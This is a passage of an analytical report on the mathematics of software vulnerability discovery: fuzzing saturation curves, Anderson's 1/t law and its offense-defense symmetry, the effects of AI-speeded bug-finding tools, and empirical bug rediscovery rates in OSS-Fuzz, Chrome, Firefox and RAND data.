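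Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes testers running a sophisticated fuzzer on a product until it seems to have nothing left to find. The next day, somebody finds many good bugs with a new fuzzer written in five lines of Python. The article concludes that how easily a bug can be found depends more on the fuzzer than on the program, and predicts that twelve different fuzzers running for a month will find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

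The article also explains why nobody can predict the final number of bugs from the curve so far. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that each turn up once in a thousand inputs and another 100 that each turn up once in a billion. After 100,000 inputs, a fuzzer has found the first hundred many times over and almost certainly none of the others. The curve is flat, and since no bug has turned up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input finds a new bug is zero. The estimate is nearly right, since the true chance is 1 in 10 million, but half the bugs are still undiscovered.

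Böhme and Falk ran AFL for 90 days on libxml2, a library that reads XML files. AFL's coverage grew steadily with each doubling of effort, then jumped, then grew steadily at a different rate. Extrapolating from the first part of the curve would have given the wrong coverage for the second part.

### OSS-Fuzz and the restarting curve

The largest collection of evidence on fuzzing comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016. It continuously runs several fuzzers on open-source projects, using harnesses supplied by the projects' developers. According to its project page, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025.

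Two image-processing programs, ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, are the clearest example of how a new fuzzing setup can restart the curve. Researchers had widely fuzzed and audited both, and one had remarked that no easy fuzzing bugs were left in ImageMagick. In December 2017 Alex Gaynor and Paul Kehrer added ImageMagick to OSS-Fuzz, followed by GraphicsMagick two months later. Gaynor recalls in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that the service began finding security issues within hours. It eventually found more than 425 in the two programs.

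Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that quiet periods often ended in large spikes of new bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) covers 878 projects and more than 70,000 issue reports. Many of the bugs were found early, and later ones were more likely to appear when code coverage changed.

The same study found more bugs when coverage rose, as one would expect if new ways of searching restart the curve, because a new harness or a better fuzzer raises coverage. But new code also changes coverage, and the study found more bugs when coverage fell too. Coverage can fall when programmers add code that no harness reaches. Some of the spikes may therefore come from new code replenishing the supply of bugs, and the overall figures don't separate the two causes. The ImageMagick case is better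 evidence that new ways of searching restart the curve, because a few hours is too short for much new code to arrive.

Böhme and Falk also saw saturation in their test. OSS-Fuzz projects supply starting files for the fuzzers, and with these files LibFuzzer often stopped reaching anything new soon after it started. Böhme and Falk had to delete the files to get a curve they could measure. Yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that even mature projects can still contain serious vulnerabilities after years of fuzzing.

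### Attackers with the same fuzzer

Fuzzers are free, so attackers can use them too. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs its fuzzers on 100 times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They put the chance that an attacker with twice as many machines as that would find another at about 15% or less. That looks too low. If a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, a doubling yields 5 × ln 2/ln 100, or 0.75 bugs on average. Leaving out the factor of five gives 15%.

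Even the figure of 0.75 leaves out luck, because a random search misses some bugs that another random search of the same length would find. Under the 1/t law, if a defender has spent search effort t and fixed everything found, an attacker who spends effort s with the same fuzzer finds on average k·ln(1 + s/t) bugs that the defender missed. In Google's case k is about 1.09, so an attacker would find an average of 1.2 such bugs with twice Google's effort, 0.75 with the same effort, and 0.1 with a tenth of it.

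OSS-Fuzz gave defenders a very large t. In 2018 Böhme estimated that it ran about 10 trillion inputs a day across more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion per project. At the speed of the libjpeg-turbo test, running 200 billion inputs a day would take about 1,600 machines. An attacker who ran the same fuzzers from the same starting files on one machine would have had almost no chance of finding anything new. The service also caught many new flaws before they reached users. Google (2017) reported that it often found flaws within hours of their being introduced.

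*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) examined 44,102 reported issues and found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days. Once OSS-Fuzz detected a bug, developers took a median of two days to fix it.

An attacker with a different fuzzer doesn't face the same disadvantage, because the defender's trillions of inputs do little to expose flaws that the defender's fuzzers can't reach. Microsoft adds that a company has a financial reason to stop fuzzing when finding the next bug would cost more than the damage that bug is likely to cause. Attackers working for a government don't need to make a profit, so they can continue past that point. The article recommends that software makers fuzz anyway, mainly to make it more expensive for new attackers to start, and that they spend more on a variety of fuzzers than on longer runs.

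How much attackers gained from fuzzing is unknown, because they don't publish their results. Google mentions at least one flaw in the first five months that both OSS-Fuzz and an independent researcher found, but that researcher was not an attacker. Ding and Le Goues found that people rarely request a CVE identifier for the vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz finds. A company that relies on the CVE catalogue to decide which updates are urgent could therefore fail to install a fix, while an attacker could learn of the flaw from the public code change.

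## Does a better bug-finding tool help attackers or defenders in the long run?

Attackers and defenders can both use fuzzers. They can also both use a program's source code, the readable text that its programmers write, and around 2002 people were arguing about whether to publish it. Supporters of open-source software said that publishing the code let thousands of volunteers find and fix its flaws. Opponents said that it also let criminals study the code. Anderson answered that, under the 1/t law, publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally in the long run.

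### Why the advantage cancels

Suppose a tool makes every flaw s times as easy to find, so that one hour of searching with it is worth s hours without it. (Anderson writes this factor as λ, but this report uses λ for findability.) Without the tool, after t hours of search and repair, searchers find k/t flaws on average in the next hour.

If defenders have the tool from the beginning, their t hours of searching equal st hours with the old method. Someone still using the old method would then find only k/(st) flaws in the next hour. But an attacker who also has the tool does s old hours of work in that hour and so finds s × k/(st) = k/t flaws, the same as if neither side had the tool.

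The layered program has 800 flaws spread evenly over eight tenfold bands of difficulty. With the old method, 10,000 hours of search remove about 425 of them, and an attacker then needs about 230 hours to find the next one. If both sides have always had a tool 100 times as fast, the same search time removes about 625 flaws, but the attacker still needs about 230 hours to find the next one.

The attacker needs about 23,000 hours if only the defenders have the tool, and 2.3 hours if only he has it. The cancellation therefore assumes that both sides have equal access to the tool.

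Anderson made the same argument in reverse, with testers who lose access to the source code and so take longer to find every bug. If each bug takes seven times as long to find, one that took ten minutes now takes 70. But a product that needed 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures still needs 10,000, because users also take seven times as long to encounter the remaining bugs.

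A head start with a better tool also matters less as others do more testing. Suppose 50 employees test a product for a year with the source code, about 100,000 hours, and the code makes them 100 times as effective as outsiders. Their work is equivalent to 10 million outsider hours. If 50,000 outsiders then try a test version, they match that total after 200 hours each, and from then on their testing accounts for most of the combined total. Anderson used this argument to explain why open and closed software should be similarly reliable in the long run.

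In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the paper, Anderson says the argument assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that testers find them at random, and that programmers fix them at once. He compares the result to a theorem in economics that several kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions differ enormously, and the theorem is useful because it helps people see which conditions fail.

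The 1/t law predicts similar yearly vulnerability counts for two programs of similar age and initial quality, even if one has far more users. Twenty times as many users do twenty times as much testing each year, but on a program that has already had twenty times as much, so the two factors cancel, as they do for a faster tool. Anderson overlooked this when he compared Windows with GNU/Linux. In the early 2000s people reported about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He expected the extra testing to make Windows 10 to 20 times as reliable. Since it clearly wasn't, he surmised that Linux had better code or more effective testers, but the similar counts are no evidence of a difference in quality.

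### A million flaws of a billion hours each

Anderson had given a gloomier example a year earlier, in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagined Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The computer's system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

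A million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours, together produce one failure every thousand hours, so Paddy finds a bug in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours. This error makes his argument look weaker than it is.) In the 2002 version, a defender spends a million hours, enough to remove 1,000 bugs, or 0.1%, while the attacker still needs about a thousand hours to find one.

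This doesn't contradict the symmetry argument, because the million bugs are all equally hard to find, as in the uniform program, so the 1/t law doesn't apply. Brian's search is so short compared with a billion hours that he is still on the flat part of the curve, where fixing bugs barely affects the chance of finding another. A faster tool moves both men further along that curve.

Suppose a program has a million bugs. The defender searches for a million hours and fixes every bug he finds, and then the attacker searches for a thousand hours with the same tool. With the original tool, the attacker finds about one bug. With a tool ten times as fast he finds about 10, and with one a thousand times as fast, about 370. With one ten thousand times as fast, the defender leaves only about 45 bugs, and the attacker has less than an even chance of finding any of them. Further improvement brings that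 chance close to zero.

The figure of 370 is also about the most bugs the attacker can expect to find, however much a tool speeds up the search, if both sides use it from the start. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, N flaws yield at most N/(e·t) discoveries per hour after t hours of searching, whatever the mix of easy and hard flaws. The speed-up cancels out of this limit, as it does with the 1/t law. An attacker who searches for a short time A after defenders have searched for a time D can therefore expect at most N × A/(e × D) finds. With a million bugs, a thousand hours of attack and a million hours of defense, that is 368.

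Anderson also considered ways to reduce the attacker's advantage that have little to do with searching for bugs. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, which is inconvenient but requires far less effort than Brian's task. A new compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, might remove half the serious bugs if they are all of one type. Designers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. These measures reduce N, which limits how many bugs any attacker can find, however good his tools.

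### Equal effort on both sides

The pattern in Paddy's case, where faster search helps the attacker and then the defender, has a general version. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, count the zero-days that an attacker acquires, meaning the flaws that he has found and the defender has not. If a program has N flaws, and effort A by the attacker and D by the defender each turn up that many flaws at random, the expected number is

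min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better bug-finding tools to help attackers at first, then defenders once the tools can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Better tools work like more effort on both sides. In a program with ten flaws, if an attacker and a defender each find two, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days on average. If each finds five, he has 2.5, and if each finds all ten, he has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also see it in ground invasions, where a small army can't cover its whole border and a large one can.

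Their simple model assumes that finds grow in proportion to effort until no bugs are left. They report that diminishing returns don't challenge the basic mechanism. This holds at the extremes, but a heavy tail puts a long flat stretch between them. The table gives the number of zero-days the attacker holds when he and the defender have each searched independently, from scratch, for the same number of hours.

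| Hours of search by each side | Uniform program | Layered program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 30 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 26 |

The attacker's stock rises and then collapses in the uniform program, but in the layered program it stays at about 30 while the effort on both sides grows ten-thousandfold. Under the 1/t law the stock is k × ln(1 + A/D), the same formula that described an attacker following Google's fuzzers. It depends only on the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's, and is 0.69k when they are equal. The defender can reduce the stock by searching more than the attacker, but improving both sides' tools equally doesn't change it until the tools are good enough to reach the end of the tail.

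This may be one reason the general debate has gone on so long, since two people could study programs at different points on these curves, reach opposite conclusions, and both be right. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars have argued for decades about whether computer networks favour attackers, and that they lean towards yes but have not reached a consensus.

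### What the exponent decides

The cancellation is exact only when α, the power of search effort by which the discovery rate falls, is 1. Suppose the rate is C × t^(−α) for some constant C. A tool s times as fast, used by both sides throughout, turns t into st and gives the attacker s times as much search in each hour. His finds change by a factor of s × s^(−α), or

s^(1−α).

With a tool a thousand times as fast, an attacker finds 63 times as many flaws a year if α is 0.4, the same number if α is 1, and a thousandth as many if α is 2. When α is low, defenders also find many more flaws than before, but so many moderately hard flaws remain that the attacker gains more from the tool than he loses from their work.

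Most of the measured exponents lie between about 0.5 and 0.75, where a better tool favours attackers. But a program with a finite number of flaws can't sustain such a slow decline in the discovery rate forever, so the s^(1−α) rule holds only until the tool brings the search to the bend in the curve, where the rate starts to fall faster.

Some recent models in effect assume that α is 0, so finding flaws never makes the next one harder to find. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats vulnerabilities as a queue that new ones keep joining and defenders work through. In this model, the typical queue length doesn't change when AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast, but successful exploits rise more than proportionally when AI speeds up only the attackers.

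If everything in the model happens four times as fast, the queue is unchanged but there are four times as many successful attacks a year. This is what s^(1−α) gives for a fourfold speed-up at an α of 0. It differs from Anderson's result, in which attacks return to their old yearly rate because the flaws themselves become harder to find.

Even keeping the queue unchanged requires every part of the defence to speed up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that the number of attackers targeting a vulnerability grows until it is patched, and finds that the average number of exploits is finite only if this growth is slower than both discovery by defenders and patching. Suppose attacker activity grows at 10% a week, while defenders discover flaws at 15% a week and patch them at 12%. If attacker growth and patching both double, to 20% and 24%, but discovery stays at 15%, the average becomes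 infinite because a few flaws stay hidden so long and attract so many attackers.

In theory, a heavy tail would make this worse, because for any growth rate some flaws have a lower discovery rate. In practice, a flaw that defenders can hardly find is usually hard for attackers to find too, and others can join an attack only after someone has started it.

### The first years with a new tool

Anderson's symmetry applies to two sides that have always had the tool. When a tool is new, defenders have searched only with older methods, so the flaws it exposes are still in the program. As Anderson put it, the 1/t formula "holds only at equilibrium".

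Suppose α is 1 and defenders have searched a program at a steady pace for 20 years when a tool a thousand times as fast appears. Suppose also that programmers fix every flaw as soon as defenders find it and add no new code. Measured in years of search at the old pace, the defenders' total effort rises from 20 to 1,020 in the first year with the tool, and they find k × ln(1,020/20), or about 3.9k flaws. In the second year they find k × ln(2,020/1,020), or about 0.68k.

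The right-hand column of the table gives the initial rate at which an attacker finds flaws if he gets the tool at the start of each year and works as many hours as the defenders do.

| | Defenders' finds in the year | Attacker's starting rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.05k | 0.05k |
| Year 1 | 3.9k | 50k |
| Year 2 | 0.68k | 0.98k |
| Year 3 | 0.40k | 0.50k |
| Year 10 | 0.11k | 0.11k |
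| Year 21 | 0.05k | 0.05k |

For the layered program, with k at 43, the defenders go from finding about two flaws a year to about 170 in the first year with the new tool, 30 in the second and 17 in the third. Anderson's symmetry does return, but only after 20 years of work with the new tool, when the attacker is back to his old rate. That is as long as the defenders had been searching before they got the tool.

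The time it takes the attacker to fall back to his old rate is inversely proportional to how much defenders search. It takes about two years if they search ten times as much as they used to, and ten years if they search only twice as much.

The attacker's rate of 50k applies only at the start. It halves within about a week, because a week with the tool equals almost 20 years of the old search. The number of flaws he finds first over a whole year is therefore a fairer measure of how much a head start matters. If both sides start on the same day and work equally hard, that number is about 2.3k, or 100 in the layered program. If defenders have the tool to themselves for a year, it falls to about 0.54k in the attacker's first year with the tool, or 24 in the layered program. A year's head start is therefore very valuable, but it doesn't restore the old balance, because the attacker still finds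 eleven times as many flaws first as he did before the tool.

The defenders' first year is harder than it looks, because they find about 80 times as many flaws as usual and have to fix them. Anderson described a smaller version of this problem in 2002. A company that gave its source code to outside testers would see reliability fall at first, and would have to fix many more bugs to get back to where it started. He thought this might be a rational reason to keep code closed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* adds that staff with a large backlog also get worse at deciding which flaws are urgent. The attacker's numbers in the table would be higher with real patch delays.

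The length of the transition is extremely sensitive to α. These figures use the same 20 years of past search and the same tool:

| α | Attacker's yearly finds if both sides had always had the tool | Years until an attacker with the new tool is back to his old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63 times as many | 630,000 |
| 0.5 | 32 times as many | 20,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times as many | 200 |
| 1 | unchanged | 20 |
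| 1.5 | 32 times fewer | 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 times fewer | 0.6 |

A real program would run out of flaws long before the times in the top rows, so those figures are not forecasts. But when a program's curve falls that slowly, waiting for the 1/t law to restore the balance is hopeless, and relief can come only when the flaws run out.

Less mathematical work also concludes that trouble comes first, with possible relief later. An expert consultation for the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) judges that advances in AI are likely to help attackers in the near term and have long-term potential. Any relief also depends on defenders using the tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies invest in defence, and that many organisations run homegrown software, which the big suppliers don't search for bugs.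 For a small hotel with a homegrown booking site, the relevant case may be the one where only the attacker has the tool.

### Faster tools and more creative ones

We have so far assumed that the tool multiplies the findability of every flaw by the same factor. Lohn and Jackson, whose 2022 model gave a fuzzer an exponent of 3, distinguish this kind of speedup from what they call creativity, the ability to keep finding new flaws after the easy ones are gone. In their model a searcher finds C × t^(−α) flaws in week t, where C is roughly the number found in the first week. A faster searcher does more searching each week, and a more creative one has a smaller α.

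Their baseline for human searchers is a typical bug bounty program, with a C of about 6 and an α of 0.4. They compare it with the fuzzer, whose C is 85.5, and with two hypothetical AI systems. One is as creative as the humans and ten times as fast. The other starts at the human rate but has an α of 0.04, a tenth of the human value.

By their formula, the humans find about 1.2 flaws a week after one year and 0.5 after ten. If being ten times as fast means doing ten weeks of searching each week, the fast AI finds about 4.9 a week after one year and 2.0 after ten. The creative AI overtakes the fast AI after about 46 weeks and still finds 4.7 flaws a week after ten years, long after the fuzzer has stopped finding any.

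Lohn and Jackson's lesson for research funders is that tools that only find flaws faster should help defenders, because software makers can use them to remove flaws before release. Creative tools might "hurt more than they help", because they keep finding flaws for attackers to use long after release. Lohn and Jackson advise developers to aim for speed rather than creativity, though they stress that their models are highly uncertain.

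Part of this advice depends on treating the fuzzer's exponent of 3 as an α, but that exponent corresponds to an α of about 0.67. When α is below 1, faster searching alone has the effect that Lohn and Jackson fear from creativity. Making their human searchers ten times as fast multiplies the weekly finds by 10^0.6, or about four, for as long as the formula holds.

A bigger gap is that the model does not distinguish discoveries by defenders from discoveries by attackers. Five discoveries a week for ten years could mean about 2,500 flaws that the software's maker repairs or 2,500 that criminals exploit, and the formula gives the same curve for both. Lohn and Jackson discuss makers who search before release, but their model has no term for a flaw that a defender removes before an attacker finds it.

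Adding the second party doesn't directly refute them. Suppose defenders search for a year and fix what they find, and an attacker then does a tenth as much work with the same method. The attacker finds about 6 flaws with the human parameter values and about 27 with the creative AI's. So attackers gain if both sides get the creative tool and its α really stays at 0.04.

But α can't stay there unless the program has plenty of flaws. By Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling, if a searcher is still finding 4.7 flaws a week after ten years, the program must have started with at least 6,600. In a program with 800, the creative AI could keep to its curve for at most 58 weeks. Lohn and Jackson concede that the number of flaws is finite, but argue that discoveries need not slow down for many years. That may be true of an operating system, but in a smaller program the flood of discoveries they describe would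 mean that the flaws were running out.

A study of the zero-day market led to nearly the opposite advice. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, about a model the company built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, reports that rewarding better search tools drains attackers' stock of zero-days more efficiently than rewarding individual bugs. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, this is especially true for mature software. The reasoning was that the attackers' best bug hunters didn't need tools, while defenders couldn't hire or train enough experts, so a tool would raise defenders' effort much more than attackers'.

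Under the 1/t law, if the two sides start with equal effort and a tool then multiplies only the defenders' search by ten, the attacker's stock of vulnerabilities falls about sevenfold, from 0.69k to k × ln(1.1), or 0.095k. The argument that better tools favor defenders is less reassuring for AI systems that can do the expert's part of the work, because unskilled attackers can use those too.

### A tool that makes hard flaws easy

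Creativity can also narrow the spread of difficulty, which a constant α does not capture. This happens if a tool helps more with hard flaws than with easy ones, and a narrow enough spread has no heavy tail.

If a tool cut the average time to find each flaw in the layered program, measured in hours, to its square root, a one-hour flaw would still take an hour, a 10,000-hour flaw would take 100 hours, and a 100-million-hour flaw would take 10,000. The flaws would then fill four bands instead of eight, with 200 in each. Discoveries would still follow the 1/t law, with k doubled to about 87, but only until 10,000 hours.

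The table compares this levelling tool with one that is 100 times as fast on every flaw. Both take 100 hours to find a flaw of medium difficulty. In each case, defenders search for the time shown and fix what they find, then an attacker uses the same tool.

| Defenders' search (hours) | Flaws left, faster tool | Attacker's hours per find | Flaws left, levelling tool | Attacker's hours per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
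| 100 | 375 | 2.3 | 351 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 275 | 23 | 158 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 175 | 230 | 19 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 79 | 2,500 | 0 | 25 million |

For about the first 7,000 hours the levelling tool is worse for the defenders, and early on the attacker finds flaws with it nearly twice as fast. After that the program runs out of flaws. With the faster tool, the defenders have removed 90% of the flaws after 100,000 hours, but the attacker can still find one in little more than a year of full-time work.

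It is hard to tell from the first months whether a tool is exhausting a program's flaws or will go on finding them for decades. An α of 0.04 means that the rate of discovery is almost constant. An inexhaustible supply of flaws would produce such a rate, but so does the uniform program at the start, even though its flaws run out soonest. A burst of finds that doesn't slow down is therefore equally poor evidence for Lohn and Jackson's worry and for Mozilla's hope that defenders can find every flaw.

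A creative tool can also lengthen the tail by finding flaws that no earlier search could. An AI system can read the hotel website's code, work out that one guest shouldn't see another's passport details, and find the guessable booking number, which a fuzzer never would.

Suppose the levelling tool brings 400 such flaws within reach in the layered program. With the tool, the average times to find them are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 100 million hours. After 100,000 hours of search, the original 800 flaws are gone, but about 275 of the new ones remain. An attacker with the tool then finds one every 2,300 hours, slightly faster than with a tool that found every flaw 100 times as fast but brought no new ones within reach.

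## Do attackers and defenders find the same bugs?

Fixing a flaw in the hotels' booking software helps the hotels only if a thief had already found that flaw or would have found it later. If the thief is getting in through a different flaw, the fix doesn't stop him. Fixing a few dozen vulnerabilities could therefore hinder attackers severely, or fixing thousands could hinder them little, depending on how often attackers and defenders find the same ones.

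### Sparse or dense

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, asked in *The Atlantic* in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains why the answer matters. If a program has six vulnerabilities, fixing one removes a sixth of them. If it has six thousand, fixing one makes no detectable difference, and the effort of finding it is wasted. Anderson's million-flaw computer, on which Brian had a 1% chance of having found Paddy's bug, is an extreme case of dense vulnerabilities.

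A reader who commented on Schneier's blog post *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software* (2015) pointed out that repairs do little good if attackers and defenders look in different places, even when flaws are sparse. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, repairs do a lot of good even when flaws are dense.

Geer suggested measuring the density of flaws with a method that biologists use to count frogs. They might catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and release them. If they catch 62 a week later and six are marked, then probably about a tenth of the frogs in the pond are marked, so the pond holds about 41 × 62/6, or 424. (A correction for small samples lowers this to 377.) In software, two teams would test the same program separately, and the flaws that both teams found would correspond to the six marked frogs.

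The capture-recapture method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose two teams each search the layered program for 10,000 hours. Each finds about 425 flaws, and about 395 of these are the same, so the formula gives 425 × 425/395, or 457 flaws. The program has 800. The estimate is too low because both teams found nearly all the easy flaws and hardly any of the hard ones, so it includes few flaws beyond those they found. Geer knew of this problem and suggested a remedy from earlier research on software design, which is to sort flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. But this works only if more than one person finds some of the same flaws in each group, which doesn't happen in the hardest groups.

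### Why the rediscovery rate depends on the flaw

The two teams' finds overlap by 93%, and the overlap would be 95% after a million hours each. In both cases, each team has about 30 flaws that the other lacks, and these are the ones that matter to an attacker. The overlap is high because it consists mostly of easy flaws that everybody finds.

A more useful figure is the chance that someone else will find a flaw that a searcher has just found. Suppose people have searched a program for *t* hours, and the flaws follow the 1/t law. As shown earlier, the next hour yields k·e^(−λt) flaws at each findability λ, which adds up to k/t. If the finder keeps quiet while others search for another *s* hours, each of these flaws stays hidden from them with a chance of e^(−λs). The flaws that stay hidden therefore add up to k/(t + s). Dividing this by k/t gives the share that nobody else finds, t/(t + s),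 so the share that somebody rediscovers is

s/(t + s).

The table compares this with the uniform program, where the chance doesn't depend on how much searching came before.

| Further search by others (hours) | Uniform program | Layered program, flaw found after 10,000 hours | Layered program, flaw found after 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 50% | 9% |
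| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

As a heavy-tailed program gets more scrutiny, a newly found flaw becomes less likely to be rediscovered soon, because the flaws being found are harder to find. HackerOne's simulation of the zero-day market showed a similar pattern, with rediscovery rates of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for hardened software.

### Counting second finders

In 2005, Ozment made the first careful count of rediscovered flaws in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, to test Rescorla's claim that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. Ozment went through the bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and checked, from the reporters' announcements or by email, whether they had worked independently. Of 182 flaws with a named reporter,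 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent reporters.

The gap between a flaw's first and second finders can be weeks or years. Three people reported one of these flaws on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, and Microsoft patched it six days after the last report. Microsoft learned of another around April 2002 and still had no patch when a second person found it in August 2004.

Ozment thought 7.7% was probably too low an estimate of the rediscovery rate. A second finder has no reason to come forward once a patch is out, so Ozment could count only people who found the flaw while Microsoft was working on it, which usually took less than three months. Microsoft may also not have credited every repeat finder. But the estimate could also have been too high, because Microsoft might have treated two different flaws as one.

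In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016, along with working exploits for them. They used the collection as a stand-in for the stock of a government with advanced hackers, and checked how many of the flaws had since become public. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years.

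These figures are rough. A stock that steadily lost 5.7% of its flaws a year would have an average life of about 17 years, which is hard to reconcile with 6.9 years. The study had accurate dates for only about 127 of the flaws. It also counted only rediscoveries that became public, so a flaw that a foreign intelligence agency found and kept secret would still count as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that this doesn't quite match critics' main concern.

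Herr, Schneier and Morris published much higher rediscovery rates the same year in *Taking Stock* (2017). They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, from four open-source projects and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Project | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
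| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug tracker, some of which marked repeat reports by the same person or by Google's automatic fuzzing system. The researchers then checked the labelled duplicates by hand. They still counted a flaw as a duplicate if both the fuzzing system and an outsider had found it, since criminals can run fuzzers too.

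The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, independently found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had sat in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

### Why the rates differ so much

At about three months, the rediscovery rate was 0.87% in the RAND collection, 9.5% in Chrome and 20.2% in Android. Errors in the dates could not explain a gap that wide.

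Differences between the flaws probably explain much of the gap between Chrome and RAND. A group that supplies exploits keeps flaws that are useful in an attack and likely to last, while a bug tracker collects whatever people report, including many easy flaws in new code. In the layered program, the chance of rediscovery in the next 1,000 hours falls from 9% to 1% if the search so far is ten times as long, so the gap is about what we would expect if the RAND flaws were ten times as hard to find. RAND also counted a rediscovery only when a member of the public found a flaw that a specialist group already had, while in the browser data any two reporters finding the same flaw counted.

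Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) observed in their joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that a low collision rate might mean either that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are hard to find. In a heavy-tailed program, vulnerabilities are both dense and hard to find.

A flaw's severity is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, 28.1% of the second tier and 25.8% of the third. In Chromium, however, critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate, perhaps because they earn the largest rewards and so attract the most bug hunters.

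Flaws found three or more times give a better test of whether some flaws are harder to find than others. If all flaws were equally easy to find, a flaw found twice would be no more likely than any other to be found again. Herr and colleagues report that about 20% of the flaws found at least twice in Chrome, and about 30% of those in Firefox and Android, had a third finder. The table compares these shares with what two simple models predict from the overall rates. In a program that follows the 1/t law, the expected share equals the overall rediscovery rate.

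| Project | Flaws with a second finder | Of these, share with a third | Expected if all flaws were equally easy | Expected under the 1/t law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 10.8% | about 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Firefox | 14.0% | about 30% | 7% | 14% |
| Android | 21.9% | about 30% | 12% | 22% |

The equal-difficulty model is wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 4. The 1/t law does better, but rediscoveries concentrate on a few flaws even more than it predicts. Some flaws go unpatched for longer, which gives more people time to find them. Some bounty hunters also submit the same flaw under several names, which makes the observed shares too high. Finders can also influence one another. Ozment noted that people use similar tools, and that when someone announces a new type of mistake, others look for it in the same popular products. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics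 libraries alone.

### What the browser records add

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined 25,358 security reports on Chromium and 6,066 on Firefox, up to 2022. They separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, from those that affected only development releases, which mainly testers use.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
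|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Flaws in Chromium's development releases appear easier to find than those in its stable releases. On any given day, a development flaw was about three times as likely to be rediscovered, even though less than a sixth as many outsiders were reporting development flaws. Stable flaws can seem easier at first because they were open to rediscovery for more than six times as long and had more reporters. In Firefox, the daily chance of rediscovery was about the same in both kinds of release, but a third fewer outsiders were reporting development flaws. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers catch many of the easy flaws before release, which leaves the flaws in stable versions harder to find. The number of reporters is only a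 rough measure of effort, though, especially since Google's own fuzzers also search the development versions.

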